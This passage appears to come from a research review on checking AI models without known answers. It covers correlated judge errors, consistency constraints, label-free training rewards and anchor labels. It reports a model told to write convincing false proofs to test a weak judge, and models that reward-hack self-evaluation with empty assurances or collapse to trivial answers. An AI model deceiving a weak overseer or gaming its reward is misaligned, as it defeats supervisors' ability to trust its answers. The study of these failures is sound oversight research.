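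Two copies of one model in separate conversations can meet the conditions of the theorem, since it allows provers to agree on a strategy beforehand. But the copies no longer count as separate if one can guess the other's question, because it can then also work out how the other will probably answer. Even if they are separate, their agreement may be weak evidence that their answer is true. The calculation with two witnesses showed that agreement is good evidence only if mistaken witnesses tend to give different answers, and copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

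### Do different models make different mistakes?

Questioning models from different developers may not solve this problem, because their errors also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for the models' developers and designs.

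*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

When models act as judges, a common way to measure the overlap is to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the estimate is

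n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this to judges who picked the better of two responses. The table shows their results on the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
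| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel of three models from different companies was the most accurate, but its members made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors were even more correlated than those of two versions of a small Qwen model that differed only in fine-tuning seed, for which Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Mistakes in the reference answers may explain some of this, because very accurate judges would all be marked wrong wherever the reference was wrong.

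Other panels had similar problems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations were worth 2.6. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so choosing judges from different families helped, but not much.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why such a reduction may have little effect. They consider two models that judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept the same false claim at the rate

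p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%. In tests with one kind of probe on the models' activations, choosing models from different families also lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, and the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

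Gorbett and colleagues also tested how many of these shared errors a contradiction check can catch. They used pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, the check proves that they share an error. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

The contradiction check caught between 20% and 98% of the shared errors, depending on the test, when probes were trained on only one claim from each pair, and between 5% and 77% when they were trained on both. These probes learned from correct labels rather than from constraints alone. But Gorbett and colleagues point out that a system trained to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, so a contradiction check will miss almost all its errors.

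### Slips that remain in strong systems

Chess offers some evidence that consistency improves more slowly than capability. Leela Chess Zero evaluates a position by exploring possible continuations, and Fluri and colleagues varied how many it explored. Increasing the number eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, reduced the number of inconsistencies only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The relationship between search and inconsistencies was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If it continued, reducing the inconsistencies a hundredfold would take between about 160 and 6,100 times as much search.

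The remaining inconsistencies can also take effort to find. With 1,600 continuations, an algorithm that searched for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random testing did.

These results are encouraging for supervisors who rely on consistency checks, since even a superhuman engine still makes visible inconsistencies. But Leela had not been trained to pass the checks and was not maintaining a falsehood. It could easily pass one of them by averaging its evaluations over the eight equivalent orientations of any position where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference. This would take about eight times as much computation, but it would remove every inconsistency between the orientations, whether or not the evaluations were accurate.

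Qiu and colleagues tested deliberately false answers. They had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics, once honestly and once with instructions to write solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, a model far too small to follow the mathematics. They scored the solutions in two ways. The first was simply how probable the judge found each solution by itself. The second was how much more probable the solutions became when the judge saw them together:

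log₂ P(all the solutions together) − Σ log₂ P(each solution alone)

For example, if the judge gives two solutions a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, but raises the second to 1 in 100 after seeing the first, the score is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

The deceptive solutions looked better than the honest ones by the first measure but worse by the second. So a weak judge that could not recognise a false solution could still detect that a group of false solutions fitted together less well than honest ones. This is the best direct evidence here that lying reduces coherence, and it comes from a case where the solutions' author was much more capable than the judge.

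However, this test was mild because GPT-5 had instructions to be convincing but no training to make its false solutions predict one another. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure might not detect natural deception or deception learned through adversarial training. Constraint-only supervision would put this kind of training pressure on a model.

### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of more capable models become more systematic. Their study, which came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, splits a model's average error into two parts:

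error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when the model tries again, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but all from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

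Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors varied between attempts. Larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions, but on hard ones they stayed about as varied or became more so. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step. The larger ones reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

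The result on reasoning length is compatible with Althoubi's finding that reasoning made wrong answers more alike, because the effect can depend on why a model reasons for longer. Hägele and colleagues found that giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors slightly more consistent. Errors varied much more when a model spontaneously reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same problem.

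*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay from an online forum, objects that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. Under the definition, a model that rarely makes mistakes is very incoherent if those mistakes are random, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. The essay also disputes the reported effect of size. For the Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

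A reply on behalf of the study accepted part of this criticism. It clarified that the study measured the consistency of errors across samples and had not examined whether errors within a single transcript were correlated. It also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for more advanced AI.

Suppose a model makes up a different false story on each run but sticks to it throughout that run. Its errors would vary greatly between runs, so it would score as highly incoherent on the study's measure, even though every story satisfied all the constraints. Asking the same question in several separate runs would expose this model, but would not expose a model that told the same false story every time.

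## Does adding more constraints leave only the truth?

A supervisor who fears that a false solution will satisfy the existing constraints can add more constraints. Each new one takes work, but it helps only if it rules out a false solution that all the others allow.

Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the solution sets of the separate constraints. The answers that satisfy every constraint are the ones that all these sets share:

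S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ ∩ …

Adding a constraint either shrinks S or leaves it unchanged. If a change to the answers is a symmetry of every constraint, it is also a symmetry of S, no matter how many constraints there are. For example, more pictures of Mario and Peach would not show that a network had put the three states in the wrong order.

Forecasting has an even stricter limit. Logical relations between events hold in every possible world, so checking more of them can never rule out a forecaster who is certain that the wrong world is the actual one.

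### Rules for the sine function

Segura, Sánchez and colleagues give a simple example of a relation that can be checked without an answer key. The sine of x equals the sine of π − x, so a program that computes sines should give the same result for 12 as for π − 12. Suppose a network f has to learn the sine function from this rule and four others from school trigonometry. The table shows what each rule adds to the ones above it.

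| Rule | A false solution that it newly excludes |
|---|---|
| f(π − x) = f(x) | f(x) = x |
| f(−x) = −f(x) | the same number for every angle, unless that number is 0 |
| f(x + 2π) = f(x) | none, because it follows from the two rules above |
| f(x)² + f(π/2 − x)² = 1 | 0 for every angle, or twice the true sine |
| f(3x) = 3f(x) − 4f(x)³ | a wave that jumps between about 0.71 and −0.71 (apart from isolated points) |

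The five rules still allow −sin x, and they allow sin(kx) for every odd number k. A network that learned sin(3x) would be right at 45 degrees, but at 30 degrees it would give 1 instead of 0.5. Adding the textbook formula for f(5x) would not exclude any of these functions, because they all satisfy it. A preference for smooth functions would favour sin x over sin(5x), but −sin x is as smooth as sin x.

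A different kind of rule, requiring the function to rise steadily between 0 and 90 degrees, excludes all the false solutions at once. The true sine meets this requirement, but −sin x falls over that range and the other false solutions go up and down.

### A trillion checks and a million survivors

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, studied how to test a program using relations between its own outputs. Their linearity test shows how little a very large number of checks can settle. Take a function f that reads 20 bits and answers 0 or 1. Add two inputs bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, so that 110 + 011 = 101. The constraint is that for every pair of inputs,

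f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs and therefore about 1.1 trillion pairs to check. The checks exclude nearly everything, since the number of possible functions has 315,653 digits. But 1,048,576 functions pass every check. They all have the form

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₂₀x₂₀

where each a is 0 or 1 and decides whether the function counts that bit. Every input is a sum of inputs that contain a single 1, so the constraint fixes all the other answers once those 20 are given. The 20 answers themselves can be anything.

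Any two of these functions disagree on exactly half of the inputs. At least one bit counts in one function and not in the other, and flipping that bit changes whether the two agree. So if one of the surviving functions is the truth, each of the other 1,048,575 is right on only half of the inputs, which is no better than random guessing.

Most of the trillion checks are redundant. A function of this kind has 1,048,576 unknown answers, and the constraint leaves 20 of them free. By linear algebra, 1,048,556 well-chosen checks would rule out the same functions, and the rest follow from those checks. All the checks share a symmetry, in that the sum of any two functions that pass also passes.

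Twenty known values can be enough to determine all the coefficients, a₁ to a₂₀, if they are the answers for the inputs with a single 1. Other choices may not be enough. The answer for the input with no 1s is always 0, so it adds nothing, and 20 inputs that all have a 0 in the last place leave a₂₀ undetermined.

Further constraints can also leave only the true function. Suppose the supervisor knows that the order of the bits makes no difference. All the a's must then be equal, which leaves only two functions, one that always returns 0 and one that returns 1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd. If the supervisor also knows that the answer is sometimes 1, only the second remains. The supervisor didn't need any known answers, but these constraints together completely define the function. There is no such definition from which to derive next year's battery prices.

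Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how a program can use the constraint to correct itself. Suppose a program matches one of the surviving functions on 99% of inputs. To find the answer for x, pick a random input r and calculate f(x + r) + f(r). Each term matches the function 99% of the time, so the sum matches at least 98% of the time, even if the program's direct answer for x doesn't. Taking the majority answer over several choices of r makes a mismatch very unlikely.

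Self-correction moves the program to the nearest consistent function, whether or not that function is the right one. If the program is close to a false function that satisfies the constraints, self-correction removes the scattered differences between them and leaves a consistent function that is wrong on half of all inputs. A supervisor who looked for inconsistencies might have noticed a problem before the correction, but could not afterwards.

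### Testing software without an answer key

Software engineers have used constraints for decades in what is called metamorphic testing. For example, a program might find the shortest path between two points in a network of two-way roads. Swapping the start and the destination should not change the length of the path. If it does, the program has a fault, which testers can detect without knowing the correct length.

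In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) give evidence that a few such relations can catch most of the errors an answer key would catch. They took five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines and used software to make 4,733 faulty copies, each with one small change, such as a different arithmetic or comparison operator. Students with no practical experience of testing received three hours of training, then had 90 minutes per program to write down relations, and found 99 valid ones.

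The researchers compared these relations with two other ways of finding faults. One noticed a fault only if the program crashed, and the other compared every output with that of the correct program. If these methods find C and K faulty copies, and the relations find M, the share of the gap that the relations close is

(M − C) / (K − C)

| Program's task | Relations found | Share of the gap closed by all of them | Relations needed, on average, to close 90% |
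|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a point's nearest neighbours | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Simplifying a finite automaton | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Covering a set with a few subsets | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

(A share can exceed 1 because the relations ran the programs on some inputs that the comparison with the correct program did not include.)

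Nineteen of the 99 relations each closed at least 90% of the gap on their own, while 14 closed less than 10%. Liu and colleagues suspected that relations about the same property of a program detect the same faults, so they had four experienced assessors group the relations by similarity. On average, relations from different groups detected more faults than the same number chosen at random, as one would expect if similar constraints exclude similar errors.

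The relations also revealed three faults that the programs' original authors had made. One was an index in the matrix program set to 0 instead of 1, which 17 of the 22 relations for that program exposed.

These results are encouraging, but ordinary software is an easier case than a model trained on constraints. Each faulty copy differed from a correct program in only one place, and nothing selected the copies for passing the tests. A small accidental change will usually break some relation. It is unlikely to produce, for example, a program that doubles all distances, which would still satisfy the swapping rule.

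The share of candidates that are correct before testing matters as much as the tests. Suppose a set of constraints passes every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. If half of all candidates are correct, only about 5% of those that pass are wrong. If one in a thousand is correct, about 98% of those that pass are wrong. Competent programmers usually produce something close to correct, so the first case describes their work fairly well. The second may be closer for a network that starts from random weights, or for a language model given a question far beyond human knowledge. Training also alters a failing model step by step until it passes, rather than picking candidates at random, so it can reach false solutions that would almost never arise by chance.

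### Catching invented data

People who fabricate scientific data want it to look real, so they resemble an optimizer a little more than a programmer who makes a mistake does. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), Hartgerink and colleagues asked participants to invent results for well-known psychology experiments, then tried to distinguish them from real results.

Their more detailed test used the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink if the word names a different colour. The researchers had 28 invented sets of raw data and 21 that they took to be genuine. Counting how often each digit occurred was no better than chance at telling the two apart. The researchers also checked for an implausible amount of variation, for effects that were too large, and for variables not related to each other as they are in real data. These checks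 did fairly well to excellently.

A second test used only summary statistics on the anchoring effect, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. It included 39 invented sets and 36 genuine ones. Variation and the size of the effect again helped to tell them apart, but a new method based on p-values did poorly.

Someone inventing data can easily produce a believable average, but it is harder to also get the spread and the relationships between several measurements right. So this study, like the one on software, supports using varied checks. It is less clear how well the checks would work against a determined opponent, because the participants had not practised against them and the results were mixed on whether using a random number generator made invented data harder to detect.

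A model with access to real Stroop data could avoid many of the participants' mistakes. It could learn the averages, the spread and the links between variables together, then generate new "participants" from that pattern. The generated data might pass every one of these checks even though nobody had taken part in an experiment. Another check would help only if it tested something the model had not learned to copy.

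These statistical checks also differ from constraints because true data can fail them. Real experiments sometimes produce unusually large effects, so training a model to pass such checks would discourage some true but surprising answers along with the false ones. Hartgerink and colleagues oppose widespread or automatic use of their tools, partly because false alarms may be frequent when the tools' assumptions don't hold. They recommend comparing suspicious data with genuine data on the same topic, which means relying on anchors. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) describes existing research on such methods as largely inconsistent.

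### Agreement across paraphrases

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried to stop majority voting from collapsing by rewarding agreement across two wordings of the same problem. A language model rewrites each mathematics problem in different words, and the model in training answers both versions several times. The most common answer to each version is then treated as the correct answer to the other.

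Training with paraphrases excludes answers that depend on the wording of a problem. It still allows a model to answer 0 to everything, since that answer is the same in any wording, or to make the same mathematical mistake on both versions. This training remained stable on the 7,500 problems of the MATH collection, where ordinary majority voting collapsed, but it collapsed on about 14,100 problems from DAPO.

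Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases of the MATH problems were more varied. Rewriting increased sentence complexity by 9% for MATH and 4% for DAPO, according to ratings by a large language model. If they are right, the stability came from how different the two versions looked to the model, and a more capable model might still recognise them as the same problem.

Their other method takes the votes from a second copy of the model, the teacher, whose weights follow those of the model in training slowly:

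new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

The number α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. Over 300 steps, this schedule would leave more than a fifth of the original model's weights in the teacher. Training with the slow teacher was stable on every set of problems. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH test problems after training on DAPO.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
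|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 39.2% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 42.8% |
| Vote on a paraphrase | 73.8% | 46.0% |
| Vote of a slow teacher | 77.8% | 49.8% |
| Slow teacher's vote on a paraphrase | 79.2% | 48.6% |
| Correct answers | 83.6% | 49.4% |

The 73.4% for majority voting was measured before the collapse, after which the same model scored 2.8%. Its score on a test of reasoning about code hardly changed, from 53.0% to 52.8%, probably because the collapse affected the final answer that the model puts in a box, and the code test does not use boxes.

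The slow teacher adds no constraint. If the teacher and the model in training both answered 0 to everything, they would agree perfectly and the model would get the maximum reward. The slow teacher works like the fixed votes that Shafayat and colleagues used, except that a drifting model loses reward only until the teacher catches up. A frozen teacher, whose votes do not improve as the model does, usually led to lower accuracy than a slow one.

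It is hard to tell from these runs whether the slow teacher prevents collapse or only delays it. They lasted about 300 steps of 128 problems each, or some 38,000 problems in all. In He and colleagues' experiments, ordinary majority voting with its most stable settings went about four passes through DAPO, or roughly 70,000 problems, without collapsing. The comparison is rough because the models were different, but the run with the slow teacher would have to be much longer to settle the question.

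### Agreement along the path of reasoning

Voting uses only final answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) bases a reward on the steps leading to those answers. Its method, CoVo, first collects the different final answers that a model gives to a problem. After every step of each solution, it then calculates which of those answers is most probable under the model, given the steps so far.

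Two numbers describe each solution. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's final answer is the most probable. Volatility is how far into the solution the last step at which it isn't occurs. If the final answer is the most probable at eight of ten steps, and the last exception comes 30% of the way through, the solution's consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.3.

Before training, these numbers distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones well. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, average consistency was 0.82 for correct solutions and 0.24 for incorrect ones. Average volatility was 0.31 for correct solutions and 0.82 for incorrect ones. The model typically moves toward the answer early in correct solutions, while in incorrect ones it switches between several answers.

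The simplest form of CoVo's reward subtracts volatility from consistency and averages the result over all solutions with the same answer. The main form treats each solution as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, then measures the length of the average arrow. Turning all the arrows by the same angle does not change the length of their average, so volatility has no effect on the reward if every solution in a group is equally volatile. CoVo also adds a bonus for less predictable steps, to keep the solutions varied.

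In one run, CoVo's reward stayed accurate while the accuracy of majority voting fell. But after training, CoVo beat majority voting on the MATH test by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points on three models, and it did about as well as training on correct answers.

The reward does not exclude confident mistakes. A model that gave "the answer is 0" in its first line, and kept to it, would have a consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0. The measure works because untrained models tend to waver when they are wrong, but training on it rewards them for not wavering. Majority voting can lock in a wrong answer, and Zhang, Yao and colleagues do not prove that CoVo avoids this. He and colleagues tested neither CoVo nor agreement across paraphrases in their experiments on collapse.

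### Checks that are sufficient

For some tasks, every answer that passes the check is correct, though there may be many such answers. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, the player must reach a target using given numbers. With 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 24, both 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 are solutions. It does not matter which one a model finds, since anyone can check the arithmetic.

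He and colleagues consider such checks a more promising basis for training without labels than any form of self-agreement. Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check, and a checker that does not depend on the model remains just as reliable when the model improves. For example, finding the integral of a function can be difficult, but a computer can quickly compare a proposed answer with the original function at many points. (Adding a constant to the integral passes the check too, but mathematicians count all those answers as correct.)

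They put running a program against test cases in the same category, but this is a weaker check because tests cover only some inputs. A program can pass them all and fail on another input, so false solutions remain unless the tests cover every case that matters.

A proof checker is much stricter. In Lean, the best-known one among mathematicians, the user writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether a human could follow it.

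A mathematician can take weeks or years to find a proof that Lean can check in seconds, as He and colleagues point out. A model can therefore earn rewards for proving theorems even if nobody knows a proof beforehand. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language.

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot verify that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. Take VP ≠ VNP, a statement from the theory of computation. It concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. In plain terms, it states that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n table grows faster than any fixed power of n. Suppose someone translated it like this:

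*There is a polynomial p such that computing the n-by-n permanent takes more than p(n) operations when n is at least 2.*

This statement is easy to prove, although it looks similar to the original. The permanent depends on all n² numbers in the table, and combining them takes at least n² − 1 operations, which is more than n. The original makes the claim for every polynomial, not just one. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement.

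A formal statement can also have assumptions that contradict each other, as in "let n be an even prime number greater than 2". Any conclusion then follows, and Lean will accept the proof. If a model wrote its own formal statements and was rewarded for proving them, the reward would favour such errors, because they make the proof easier. Using badly translated problems only for practice is less risky, since a wrong translation is usually still a genuine problem. The harm comes when someone mistakes a proof of the translation for a proof of the original claim.

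People can guard against this by reading the statement and the definitions it relies on, which are usually far shorter than the proof. They can also test a definition on a case they know. For example, the permanent of a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second is ad + bc, so a formal definition that gave ad − bc would describe the determinant instead.

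## How many known answers does it take to fix the rest?

Most questions can't be checked as strictly as a proof, so a supervisor can add anchors (questions with known answers). About 300 random anchors are enough to test a finished model. The supervisor needs more to choose among the solutions that the constraints allow, but the number of anchors needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of solutions. In one training experiment, true answers to 1% of the questions prevented a collapse, but in another, true answers to 20% did not.

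### Testing one model

Suppose a model has answered a large number of questions. A supervisor picks 300 of them at random, finds out the correct answers, and sees that the model got all 300 right. If a share e of all its answers are wrong, the chance of this result is

(1 − e)³⁰⁰

With e = 1%, the chance is 4.9%, and with a higher error rate it is smaller. The supervisor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

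Doctors use the same calculation for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the rule that after n cases without a complication, where n is more than 30, the highest plausible risk is 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this "Rule of Three" very accurate for large n. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 answers with no mistakes. The total number of questions hardly matters. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

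The rule assumes that the model was fixed before the checks. Suppose a supervisor has 20 models that are each wrong on 1% of questions, tests them all, and keeps any that makes no mistakes. If their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Training searches through far more candidates than that, so answers the supervisor used in training cannot also serve as the test.

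### Choosing among many solutions

Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, work out how many labels a learner needs when it also has constraints. Suppose the constraints leave N solutions. A false solution that is wrong on more than a share ε of questions matches m random labels with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any of the N solutions does so is at most N times as large. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

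m = (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Solutions that satisfy the constraints | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 990 |
| 1 million | 1,680 |
| 1 trillion | 3,060 |

The first row is the test of a single model. Constraints and labels complement each other here. A constraint that reduces a trillion solutions to a million saves about 1,380 labels, and the labels then exclude false solutions that no constraint can. (The linearity example needed only twenty well-chosen labels because each of its false solutions is wrong on half of all inputs.)

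Balcan and Blum's own formula has 2/δ in place of 1/δ, because it also allows for the risk of checking the constraints on too few examples. It counts solutions that break the constraints in up to a share ε of cases. It relies on four assumptions:

- The learner can represent the true solution.
- The true solution satisfies the constraints.
- The labelled questions are a random sample of the questions that matter.
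- The learner finds a solution that fits both the labels and the constraints.

If the truth breaks the constraints in a share t of cases, the count has to include every candidate that breaks them in up to t + 2ε of cases, which may be a far larger set. A plausible constraint can also do harm. For example, some methods assume that the boundary between two categories runs where examples are rare. Ben-David (2008) shows that this assumption can lead to poor accuracy even when each category follows a simple bell curve.

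The formula also shows when constraints don't help. Majority voting does not connect different questions, so with 10,000 yes-or-no questions it leaves 2^10,000 solutions. The formula then gives about 690,000 labels, many more than there are questions. Labels for some questions can improve the answers to others only if the model's prior connects them.

### When one label is enough

Balcan and Blum need only one label in the most favourable case. Their example is sorting web pages using two descriptions of each page, the words on the page and the words in links to it. The constraint is that both descriptions must lead to the same category. They assume that the two descriptions are independent within a category.

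Suppose the categories are "yes" and "no", and a classifier wrongly says "yes" to 30% of the descriptions of "no" pages. Its two readings will disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of those pages. To be consistent, it has to give nearly the same answer to every page in a category. That leaves four solutions: the truth, the truth with the categories swapped, "yes" to everything and "no" to everything. The learner can discard the last two if it finds a consistent solution that uses both answers, and it then needs only one label to choose between the first two.

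Balcan and Blum add that if the true solution is not guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, the learner needs about 1/ε additional labels to validate the result. For an error rate ε of 1%, that is about 100 labels, or 300 for the confidence level used above. The assumption of independence also rarely holds for two answers from one language model.

A learner can fit the known answers without learning anything from them. Suppose 10,000 documents form two groups of 5,000, one whose correct label is "yes" and one whose correct label is "no". Each document is linked to every other document in its group, and another 250,000 links run between the groups. The constraint is that linked documents should have the same label, so the correct labels violate it 250,000 times. A supervisor labels six documents from each group. A function that labels the six known "yes" documents "yes" and everything else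 "no" matches all twelve known labels and violates the constraint only about 30,000 times, yet it is wrong on almost half the documents.

Balcan and Blum avoid this by having the learner first use the constraints to list solutions that differ substantially, and only then look at the labels. The function that singles out six documents is nearly the same as answering "no" to everything, so the learner treats it as that solution, which the known "yes" documents contradict. Ordinary training instead adjusts the model to the labels and the constraints at the same time.

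### True answers for 1% of prompts

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how few anchors can stabilise training. They had Qwen3-4B-Base solve school mathematics problems. The same model then read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the model was trained on the correct answers.

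When training continued much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became full of empty assurances and repetitions of the final answer. In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and needs $18 for free delivery. The model gave the answer 12 before doing any calculation, then wrote that the order came to $18 and that 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

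Rentschler and Roberts then put the true answer into the evaluator's prompt for a random share of the problems. With true answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, or about one problem per training step, it declined only slightly. The true answer affected the reward only through the evaluator, which is much less likely to approve a wrong answer when its prompt includes the right one. The model that wrote the solutions could not distinguish the problems that had this extra check from the others.

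The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Raising the evaluator's confidence from 90% to 99% adds only 0.095 to the reward. If the evaluator sees the true answer and its confidence falls from 90% to 0.1%, the reward drops by 6.8. One exposed error therefore cancels the gain from being more persuasive on about 70 other problems.

### True answers for 20% of prompts

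Majority voting has been harder to stabilise. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on the DAPO competition problems. They replaced the vote with the correct answer on 20% of the problems, chosen either at random or by their own method, CARE. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model size (parameters) | Votes only | Correct answers for a random 20% | Correct answers for 20%, CARE | Correct answers for all |
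|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Random anchors made almost no difference, and training with them still collapsed. A rough calculation suggests why. Let p be the share of problems with a known answer. A model that answers 1 to everything earns full reward on the rest, so its average reward is about 1 − p. A model that tries to solve the problems, with accuracy a on the anchors and agreement m with its own votes elsewhere, earns pa + (1 − p)m. This is the larger reward only if

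p > (1 − m) / (1 − m + a)

With a = 0.4 and m = 0.6, anchors would have to cover more than half of the problems. On easy problems, with a = 0.9 and m = 0.95, just over 5% would be enough. Even then, the model could learn a different wrong answer to each hard problem that has no anchor.

CARE uses two small classifiers. One predicts whether a vote is right, and CARE keeps the votes that seem most reliable. The other predicts which problems would change the training signal most if they had a correct answer, and CARE requests labels for those. They are mainly problems where the vote is wrong but some of the model's solutions are right. If none of the solutions are right, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the correct answer. CARE discards the remaining problems.

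Discarding unreliable votes seems to matter as much as choosing the labels well. Every other method that Wang and colleagues compared improved when they removed the voted answers and trained only on the labelled 20%.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, came to a similar conclusion with 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems. Training on the labelled problems alone gave an accuracy of 39.4%. Adding the unlabelled problems and rewarding agreement or confidence on them gave between 39.2% and 40.0%. Their method tracks how often the model's solutions to each problem match the correct answer, or the most common answer if the problem is unlabelled, over the course of training. It uses an unlabelled problem only if its match rate changes in much the same way as the average for the labelled ones. This raised accuracy to 42.6%, close to the 43.1% from training on 4,000 labelled problems.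 The labels helped more when they were used to decide which majority answers to trust than when they only supplied a fixed share of the reward.

### Stopping in time

A supervisor can also keep the known answers out of training and use them to decide when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and measured the model's accuracy on them while training it with a majority-vote reward. That accuracy peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on several other sets of problems. Stopping there preserved almost all of the improvement.

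Even with early stopping, giving the same answer to every problem still earns the maximum reward, so training that resumes from the saved model will probably collapse again. Early stopping also limits how much the model can learn, whereas training on correct answers continued to improve it. And the 174 anchor problems can only show a decline on similar problems. If a model slowly settled on false answers to another kind of question, its accuracy on the anchors might not fall at all.

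### Paying people to agree

Economists have studied the same problem in people. When students in a large class grade one another's essays, the teacher may want to reward careful grading without reading every essay. A method called peer prediction rewards each student according to how the grades they give compare with those other students give.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain why this can fail in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Reading an essay takes effort, but anyone can see its length at once. If all the students grade by length, they agree perfectly without having to read the essays. The teacher sees only the grades and can't tell agreement about quality from agreement about length. Gao and colleagues prove that every reward scheme of this general kind has situations in which all the students would be better off grading by something irrelevant.

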